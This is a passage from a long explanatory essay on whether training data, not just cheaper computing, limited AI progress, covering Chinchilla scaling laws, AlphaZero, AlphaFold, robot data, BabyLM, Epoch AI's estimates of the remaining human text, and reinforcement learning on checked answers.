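Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the rule surprisingly robust. The parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed from the descriptions of the models by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever counts they used. They then deliberately introduced larger errors. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but did not make it vary with the amount of computing. Only errors that affected small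 and large models differently did that, and an error of this kind had misled Kaplan's team.

Other work suggests that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the training data. Tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the ratio stays nearly constant only if researchers measure text in bytes. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepMind measured the rule for one family of models and one mixture of text, so the best ratio may differ for other developers. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that better text requires fewer tokens per parameter. For models that learn from molecules, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that the best ratio falls steadily as the amount of computing grows, although its experiments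 used at most about 10¹⁸ operations.

The formula may also need changing. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two sets of training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text. Hoffmann's formula misses this because it treats the two penalties as independent. They raised the sum of the penalties to a fitted power, which reduced the error in predicting larger runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. At the budgets of the largest current models, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters can differ a hundredfold, which means a tenfold difference in tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise found that two formulas fitted to the same runs agreed on the best model size only over a small range of computing budgets. Forecasts that extend the rule to much larger budgets therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula.

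### Small models trained for longer

The rule minimises the computing used in training but does not count the computing used to run the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, even if training it to the same quality takes more computing. Such companies train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

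That comes to about 15 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²³ operations. Under the rule, the same amount of computing would have trained a model with 78 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens, so Meta used almost ten times as much text as the rule recommends. By the corrected formula, this choice raised the loss from 1.97 to 2.02, though Videau and colleagues found the formula least accurate for such uneven combinations of parameters and tokens. In return, Meta's model needs about a tenth as much computing for each token it writes. Popular products can therefore need much more text than the square-root rule implies, which a forecaster could not infer from the price of training hardware alone.

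### What computing can't buy

The formula also predicts the lowest loss that unlimited computing could reach with a fixed amount of text. As *N* grows, the size penalty disappears and the loss approaches *E* + *B*/*D*^β. With the constants that DeepMind printed, this limit is about 4.05 for 100 million tokens, about the size of the large collections of the 1990s, and 1.94 for GPT-3's 300 billion. The corrected constants give 4.29 and 1.95. At a loss of 4.29, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1.4%, compared with 14% at 1.95.

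The figures for 100 million tokens extrapolate far beyond the fitted range, since Hoffmann's shortest runs used 5 billion tokens. They also assume a single pass over the text. Using the original β of 0.2849 instead of the rounded 0.28 lowers the first estimate from 4.05 to 3.85, which suggests that the data determine it only loosely.

Kaplan's separate formula for limited text is a useful check, because his team trained models on as little as 22 million tokens and let them reread the text until the loss stopped improving. The formula predicts a loss of about 3.5 for 100 million tokens. Losses measured on different text with different tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but all these estimates are far above 2. Muennighoff, Kim and their colleagues found that repeating the text and averaging several networks lowers the limit further, but this does not come close to removing it.

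Within limits, a developer who is short of text can make up for it with a larger model. The corrected formula gives how much computing it takes to match Chinchilla's loss with less text.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
| 300 billion | 2.2 trillion | 6.7 |
| 200 billion | about 600 trillion | about 1,200 |
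| less than 188 billion | no number is enough | – |

Halving the text increases the computing needed by only a fifth, which falling prices would offset in less than two years on any of the trends Moravec described. A further cut from 300 billion tokens to 200 billion multiplies the computing needed by nearly 200. The exact figures in the lower rows are unreliable because no one has trained such large models on so little text, but any formula with a separate limit for data gives the same pattern. A moderate shortage of text therefore only delays progress until computers become cheaper, but no fall in prices can make up for a severe one.

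### Data that doubles every three years

If the best amount of text grows as the square root of computing, a doubling of computing every 18 months requires a doubling of data every three years. If computing doubles every year, as Moravec saw in the late 1990s, data would have to double every two years. A thousandfold increase in computing requires about 32 times as much text.

The square-root rule makes the slow growth of human writing much less of a problem. With computing power doubling every 18 months, text had to grow only about 500-fold between 1997 and 2024 to keep pace. The amount people type online grew an estimated 110-fold, and the estimate of their typing habits is uncertain enough that an error in it could account for the difference.

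The machine that Moravec expected, running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that year would be to train a model with 5 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. The web of December 1997 held more than twice as many words, before any cleaning, so people had already written enough text for such a machine. By the same rule, training on a single pass through the standard collection of British English would have taken it less than a minute.

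These calculations assume that a developer's computing budget grows only as fast as computers get cheaper. But developers have also spent more and more money on each model, and the amount of text a model needs depends on the total computing used to train it. A company that spends 100 times as much in the same year needs ten times as much text. A forecaster who knew the square-root rule in 1998 would have had to predict how much developers would spend as well as the price of chips.

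### One family of methods

A defender of the hardware argument can object that the Chinchilla law describes transformers trained to predict text, not learning in general. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves wrote that future methods should aim to raise the exponents α and β. If a new method doubled β, so that the data penalty fell much faster as text was added, and left α unchanged, the best amount of text would grow as *C*^0.32. With computing doubling every 18 months, the amount of text would then need to double only every four and a half to five years.

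Changing the type of network does change the exponents. Porian and colleagues cite a study of the multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler design, where the best model size grew as *C*^0.35. Its data must therefore grow as *C*^0.65, faster than for transformers. So the shift from simple networks to transformers already reduced the need for data, and a better design might reduce it again. Porian and colleagues also note that nobody has settled whether the square-root rule holds for images, and that all these laws describe pretraining loss rather than what a model can do.

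Some evidence suggests that the rule isn't specific to one design. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a theory in which both penalties shrink with the cube root, which gives an exact square-root rule, and finds that the theory fits both Hoffmann's data and a newer set of runs. Two other theoretical papers that Porian and colleagues discuss derive the same exponent for much simpler learning systems. But these systems, like transformers, learn by fitting many parameters to many examples, so the theories don't rule out a method that works differently.

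People learn by such a method. A machine with the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain would perform 6 × 10²² operations in twenty years. Under the rule, that much computing should be matched with about 460 billion tokens, whereas a person learns a language from a few billion words at most. So the objection is right that human-level intelligence may not require this much text, but it supports the hardware forecasts only if engineers could have found such a method by the time the hardware was ready.

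## Fields where data was scarce, or where none was needed

Chips cost the same in every field, but deep learning advanced in some fields much earlier than in others. Programs mastered the board game Go years before they could write a good essay, and robots still handle household objects poorly. This uneven progress suggests that cheaper computing did not bring training data with it everywhere. The fields also differ in difficulty and funding, so comparing them is rougher evidence than an experiment. But the comparison includes cases that experiments on text can't, such as a field that needed no human examples.

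### Games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. The moves it tries most often are usually better than the network's first choices. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner. Every position then becomes a training example with two labels: the probabilities from the search (π) and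 the result (*z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Training adjusts the network's own move probabilities (*p*) and its forecast of the result (*v*) to reduce this loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c* × (sum of squared parameters)

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last is weight decay. The improved network guides a stronger search, which produces better examples for the next round.

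AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network played 29 million games in 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but also drew on human games and hand-designed features.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human Go experts. It played better than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

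*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind applied nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
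| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that searched for good moves using many hand-written rules. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two.

DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the training games and 64 to train the network, so nearly all the hardware was used to generate data. In chess, the game-playing chips finished about 1,400 games a second. A single chip would have taken five years to play the same games, and one twice as fast would have taken half as long.

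In games, computing can produce training data because the rules are a perfect simulator. A program can use them to work out which moves are legal, what position follows and who has won, without error or human help. In Go, bad moves tend to lose games, and training on the results corrects the network. A language model that trains on its own text has no such check, and neither did the programs that labelled text for Banko and Brill. But developers now train language models in a similar way to Go programs on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

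The rules of chess were just as available in the 1990s. NeuroChess, a 1995 program, trained a neural network to predict the results of games, but it won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Its computer could have generated as many games as it had time to play, so the program lacked computing power and a better method rather than data. The hardware forecasters were therefore right to leave data out in the case of games.

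Hanson had warned Moravec in 1998 that chess was among the fields where faster computers help most. Few other fields have an exact simulator. AlphaZero also can't apply what it learns in one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so each new task needs its own simulator.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank.

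Biologists set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, in 1971 and have added structures to it ever since. It reached 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, according to *Protein Data Bank PDB fifty three years young*, a history of the archive. RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's American data centre, gives a total of 250,441 in March 2026 in *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*.

RCSB PDB's *Impact* puts the cost of replacing the archive at more than $20 billion, assuming more than 200,000 structures at an average of $100,000 each. At that price, the structures available to AlphaFold cost about $17 billion, or 10,000 times as much as the labelling that Li and Deng first planned for ImageNet. RCSB PDB depends on public funding, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of that figure would far exceed the cost of training AlphaFold, which took a few weeks on 128 processor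 cores.

The archive of protein structures grew about 17-fold between 1999 and 2020, while computing power that doubles every 18 months would have grown 16,000-fold. Computers helped biologists turn X-ray and microscope measurements into structures, but somebody still had to purify each protein and, for most of them, grow a crystal.

In principle, a simulator could have replaced the archive, because proteins obey known laws of physics. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins on a supercomputer built for the purpose, but this method was far too slow to produce a training set.

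However, AlphaFold may not have needed the whole archive. Early in training, OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, was nearly as accurate with about 10,000 protein chains as with the full set. The archive held that many structures in 1999, though a sample from the modern archive is more varied. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, and the sequence databases it uses for this grew mainly because reading DNA became cheap. So the number of structures on its own probably did not determine when AlphaFold became possible. But collecting the 10,000 structures available in 1999 took nearly three decades of laboratory work that faster processors could not have replaced.

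### Robots

Moravec expected robots to lead the way to human-level AI and to gather the data for it, but robotics has made the slowest progress of the fields discussed here. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, blames a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings.

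Both of his figures are plausible. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words, which would take 90,000 years to read at four words a second without sleep. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, has more than a million recorded robot movements, which would last less than a year even at half a minute each.

To be useful for training, a recording must combine video with the commands that moved the robot's motors. Laboratories usually get these recordings by having a person steer the robot by remote control through a task, such as folding a towel, many times. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or stacking cups, but software can't yet recover the exact motion of fingers and objects from two-dimensional video.

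Factory robots could produce a lot of data, but Goldberg explains that it would be of little use for training general-purpose robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than four million industrial robots in 2023, and if all of them recorded their movements around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about nine days. But most of them repeat the same weld or stroke of paint, and companies save little of the data. A general-purpose robot needs recordings of many tasks, objects and places, and the robots that could make those recordings don't exist yet.

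Companies have since started collecting data faster. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take 11.

A robot may not need that much data, because developers can start from a model that has already learned from text and images. Physical Intelligence, another start-up, reported in April 2025 that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though not reliably. The company had used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework, and the rest of the training data came from other robots and the web. Yet in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview published in January 2026 (Goldberg and Euchner,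 2026), Goldberg still described the data shortage as massive.

Robots may also lag because their hardware is poor, with grippers that have little sense of touch and motors that wear out. But people can fold towels with these same robots by remote control, so the hardware can do much more than the programs that run it. Progress within robotics also suggests that data matters. Robots have become good at flying, walking and even backflips, which simulators model well enough for developers to generate training data with computing power. Simulators work badly for handling objects, where success depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. This comparison doesn't prove that data made the difference, because objects could be harder to handle even with a perfect simulator.

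The need for reliability is a better rival explanation. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and collected 22 years of data. That works out at about 500 packages an hour for each machine. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the time, but they still need people standing by. That error rate would be very good for a chatbot, but most kitchens would soon get rid of a robot that broke one plate in a hundred.

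Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one paying job, then letting them collect data as they work. He cites Waymo's driverless taxis as another example. He has a business interest in this approach, but he expects learning from data to prevail eventually. His approach is close to Moravec's 1998 plan, so Moravec was probably right about where robots would get their data, though not about when.

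### Languages with little text

A large language model uses the same parameters and chips to answer in Swahili as in English. The main difference is how much text it was trained on in each language, so comparing its answers in the two languages holds hardware constant better than comparing robots with chess programs. MMLU-ProX, a test published in 2025, includes the same difficult exam questions in 29 languages. Models did markedly worse in languages with little text, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Imperfect translations may explain some of this. But a model can use facts it learned in English when it answers in Swahili, so the gap probably understates how much worse a model trained only on Swahili would be.

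The by-product claim can account for part of this shortage. People who can't afford a computer or a connection write less on the web, and the price of hardware matters most to them. But the web has far more pages in Danish, which about six million people speak, than in Swahili, which more than 100 million speak. Cheaper chips would not change the habits of the many Swahili speakers who own phones but use English at school and at work, or write mostly in private messages.

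Even small collections are hard to assemble for some languages. BabyBabelLM, a set of texts like those a child might come across, covers more than 45 languages. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the set has 100 million words for the languages with the most data, but only 10 million or one million for the others.

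### Children

Children who grow up with any of these languages learn to speak it. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

BabyLM is a contest, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on 100 million words or 10 million. The larger limit happens to be the size of the standard collection of British English that researchers had in the 1990s, and BabyLM's texts include 8 million words of dialogue from that collection. The rules now allow at most ten passes through the text but do not limit computing, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The contest therefore comes close to testing what modern methods could have done with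 the text of that time, although most entrants are universities with modest computers.

Its main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. The winner of the first contest scored 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after training on 10 million. Meta's Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, scored 84%. The best entry scored about three points below people.

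On grammar, a good method made up for having about 20,000 times less text. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust rules of language from as much text as a person might encounter, though not yet in the way a person does. But most of these models fill in hidden words and can't write at length, and BLiMP doesn't test what a model knows about the world. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that even the best entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

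Bazin and colleagues are also less impressed. In their review, the best BLiMP score for a model trained on 100 million words was 86%, and no model consistently reached human level on any test of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, which tests rarer constructions that children still master, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

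Children learn language from far fewer than the trillions of words that models need. This strengthens the objection that the need comes from a flaw in current algorithms and is not a requirement of intelligence.

One reply is that evolution has already done most of the learning. Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, because animals are born with highly structured brains that let them learn very quickly. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes evolution as an outer loop of training around each individual's learning. In 1998, Bostrom had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the rewired ferrets.

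But the few billion bits that Moravec counted in the genome can hold only about 100 million words of text, so evolution can't have given children anything close to the trillions of words that a language model needs. The genome does have room for good initial wiring and good rules for learning, but engineers would call both part of the algorithm. Zador himself sees the genome as a guide to networks that learn faster. His reply therefore partly supports the objection. However, evolution needed an immense number of lives to find that wiring and those rules, and nobody knows how many trials an engineer would need.

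Another reply is that children also see, touch and act, and that adults respond to what they say. Measured in bytes, this extra information is vast, but so far it has helped models little. In the first contest, entrants who could add images, sound or other data generally did worse than those who used text alone. The organisers took this as a sign that current networks are bad at combining different kinds of input. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none of the later entries that used images beat the organisers' own simple models, and that learning through interaction did not produce better models than learning from text alone. Sight, at least, can't be essential, because children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently.

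Comparisons between children and models are too confounded to show how much data an ideal learner would need. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once, though it may remember some. Researchers don't agree on what a realistic set of texts for a child would contain, and transcribed speech made up only 19% of one winning entry's training text. The human scores on BLiMP come from 20 paid adults, each of whom judged 335 of its 67,000 pairs. Scoring people by majority vote gives 96%, which makes the models look considerably worse.

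People learn to talk without reading the web, so it was reasonable for Bostrom to expect in 1998 that engineers would soon discover how they do it. But nearly all the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed in 2026 were transformers, the same kind of network that developers train on trillions of words.

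## How much human text is left, and what developers use instead

Developers still rely on transformers, and under the Chinchilla rule they need more text whenever they buy more computing. The supply of human-written text is limited. If developers use it all, either progress slows while computers keep improving, which would count against forecasts that left data out, or developers find a way to turn computing into training data, which would partly excuse the omission.

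### Counting the text

The best-known estimate of the stock of human text comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects statistics on AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the amount of human-written text that anyone can read online at about 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times GPT-3's training set. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

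Villalobos and colleagues began with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages, with a possible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, close to the 7.3 kilobytes that Lawrence and Giles found in 1999. At four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. They also treated each number as a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which gave a median of 510 trillion.

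| Stock, before any adjustment | Tokens (trillions) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages in Google's index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| All online text, including private messages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not given |
| Video | 1,350 | not given |

The last two rows count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues made two adjustments to turn the 510 trillion into an "effective" stock. Much web text is too poor to train on, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. Because developers seldom train on the same text more than four times, they also multiplied the stock by three to five, well below the limit of about 16 in Muennighoff's formula.

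The adjustments nearly cancel. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and counting each one four times gives about 400 trillion, the figure in the full paper's charts. Epoch's summary gives 300 trillion, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the effective stock is text the model has already been trained on.

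As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much people write. They calculated from large platforms' user statistics that people put 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens online in 2024. The guess of 100 words a day for each of 5.5 billion people comes to about 250 trillion tokens, which is within that range. They added up the years to get the 3,100 trillion tokens in the table, most of them on social networks and in messaging apps that no crawler can read.

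The stock of public text grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, the number of internet users rises by 2–4% a year, and old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones arrive. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grows by 0–10% a year, whereas training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2010. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, the extra text would cover about one more year of growth in training sets.

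### The date and its revisions

To find out when training sets would reach the stock, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One simply continued the past trend from the 10 trillion tokens of a typical large training set in 2024. At 2.4-fold a year, it reaches 400 trillion in a little over four years. The other began with a forecast of the largest training run's computing, *C*, and applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter:

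*D* = √(20*C*/6)

By this formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028, needs about 408 trillion tokens. The combined projection also had a median date of 2028, with an 80% chance of falling between 2026 and 2032.

At this rate of growth, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date by only about two and a half years. For the same reason, Moravec's date depended little on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The assumed growth rate and training policy affect the date about as much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would reach the limit in 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to reduce the computing needed to run their models. With 100 times as many, they would have reached it in 2025. Meta used about ten times as many for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

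Epoch's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) had given an earlier date. It predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026, with median estimates in 2024 by both of its methods. It projected that low-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

| Epoch's forecast | What runs out | When |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | high-quality text | before 2026 |
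| June 2024 | public human text | 2026–2032 |
| later in 2024 | text in Google's index | about 2029 |
| September 2025 | public human text | possibly before 2030 |

The date moved in 2024 because developers had learned to use more of the existing text. In 2022 the Epoch team had assumed that good training data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb then showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff's results on repetition multiplied it by a further two to five. At the usual growth in training sets, a stock 30 times larger lasts about four years longer, which accounts for the whole shift from 2024 to 2028.

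Training sets did pass 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the older forecast was about right on its own definition. It was wrong about what else developers could train on, but it included the caveat that it assumed no major innovation in using data. It also put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040 at only about 20%.

The estimate of the stock has hardly changed since. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published later in 2024, estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times the largest known training set. A model should grow in proportion to its training text, so using 30 times as much text would take about 900 times as much computing. Developers would reach that in about five years if they kept quadrupling their computing every year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned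 in 2025, kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and concluded that human text might run out before 2030 but that training data as a whole would not. In November 2026, Epoch AI was still publishing new figures on computing every few weeks, but its *AI scaling* page listed no new estimate of the stock among its recent work. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 repeated the old range of dates, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

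Epoch's estimates of how fast training sets grow vary more than its estimate of the stock of human text. The 2024 paper puts growth at 2.4-fold a year, the 2025 report at 2.7-fold, and its page on dataset trends at 3.7-fold. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, training sets would reach 300 trillion in about four years at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, they would reach it in two years and seven months, in late 2026 or early 2027.

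### What developers have disclosed

Developers who release their models for anyone to download often state how much data they trained them on. Meta trained the smallest Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, on about 40 trillion tokens of text, images and video. The Chinese company Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models that month, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 in July.

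Qwen3's total is 2.4 times the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier, which puts it exactly on the trend that Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated. It equals about an eighth of the effective stock and more than a third of the distinct text. But Alibaba included trillions of tokens written by its earlier models, so it used less human text than the total. Meta's total includes pictures, because developers were already adding other material before they had used all the text.

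The companies with the most capable models seldom publish the size of their training sets. OpenAI did not give a figure for GPT-4, and Google did not give one for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens for each by assuming that the developers followed the Chinchilla rule. Leading laboratories still treated measurements of pretraining as trade secrets in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much of the stock these companies have used.

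This makes it hard to check claims that the limit has already arrived. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known claim in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He said that computing power was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and expected pretraining as developers knew it to end. A month later, Elon Musk said that AI companies had exhausted the sum of human knowledge for training. SAP's *GenAI running on empty* cites his remark as a sign of the shortage.

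Neither Sutskever nor Musk gave figures. One of the largest training sets disclosed by then, Alibaba's for its Qwen2.5 models, held 18 trillion tokens, or about 18% of the distinct text that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable. Sutskever and Musk may have known of larger training sets. They may also have meant that the best text had been used up and that more web pages added little, which would fit Epoch's 2022 forecast better than its 2024 one.

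Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, described in June 2026, is some evidence against a hard limit. The company pretrained it without any text written by language models, and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected (Microsoft AI, 2026). A large developer could still choose to pretrain on human text alone a year and a half after Sutskever's speech. But anyone collecting web pages now has the extra work of separating human writing from the output of earlier models.

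### Text from models, publishers and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, mostly in answer to customers. That is about 36 trillion words a year, more than Qwen3's whole training set. But models trained repeatedly on such output deteriorate unless developers keep the human text alongside it.

Many developers therefore have a model rewrite human text, so that the facts still come from people. Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the same collection of factual text answered about 24% of questions on a factual test correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered about 29%. Both had roughly the same amount of training, and the rewordings added no new facts. Rewording seems to make the exact text harder to memorise, as shifting the photographs did for AlexNet.

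Rewriting can also recover pages that filters discard. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to reword such pages without changing their meaning, because its researchers worry that careless rewriting reduces variety and introduces errors. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) applies a similar idea to good text that has become scarce. Its researchers reward the rewriting model according to how much each new version would help the network they are training, so the rewriting changes as that network learns. Both methods still start from human-written text.

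Not every developer was convinced at first that models should be trained on generated text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company had experimented with large amounts of it. He added that it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to feed it a quadrillion generated tokens (O'Brien, 2024, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*). By spring 2024, Anthropic had already trained its latest model partly on generated text, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*.

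Companies also buy text. OpenAI has agreements with the publishers of *The Atlantic* and *Time*, with Vox Media, and with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Such agreements give a developer legal certainty and well-edited material, but a magazine's archive is tiny compared with the web. Closed platforms hold far more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that posts on content platforms and messages in messaging apps each amount to about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of them would postpone the limit by about a year and a half. They did not expect this to happen, because it would violate users' privacy and rival companies own the platforms.

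Technology firms also pay writers and experts for new text, through data-labelling companies. Paid writing can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues imagined ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. If they worked every day of the year, they would write 70 trillion words, about the same order of magnitude as the text in Common Crawl. At $10 an hour, their wages would be about $290 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Paying for text makes sense only where a small amount is worth a lot, as with difficult problems and their answers.

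Pictures and video are plentiful, but it is unclear how much a language model can learn from them. In its longer report of 2024, Epoch AI assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video at 22 tokens each, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. The paper published a few months earlier estimated 1,650 trillion for the same two sources. Epoch's range for all data, after allowing for quality, repetition and different ways of converting pictures to tokens, was 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The upper end counts each image or second of video as 100 tokens. It would remove the data limit for this decade, but only if a second of video is as useful as 100 tokens of prose, which nobody has shown.

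### How checked answers turn computing into a training signal

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, comes closest to producing data from computing alone. It works best on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be hard to produce but a program can check them. The developer needs problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

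The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a method for R1, a model it released in January 2025. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, writing out its working each time. A program compares the final answers with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then uses how far each attempt was above or below the average:

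advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.6. Back-propagation adjusts the parameters to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Training then moves on to another problem and can return to this one later, when the model's attempts will be different.

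In effect, the model writes its own worked examples and the checker labels them. DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, with no human solutions to imitate, raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to more than 70%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens, or roughly 100,000 for each token people supplied.

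However, each attempt yields little information for the computing it uses. The success or failure of an attempt carries at most one bit, and about 0.8 bits when a quarter of attempts succeed, compared with about 10 bits for an ImageNet label. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, so computing becomes the scarce input, as the hardware forecasters assumed.

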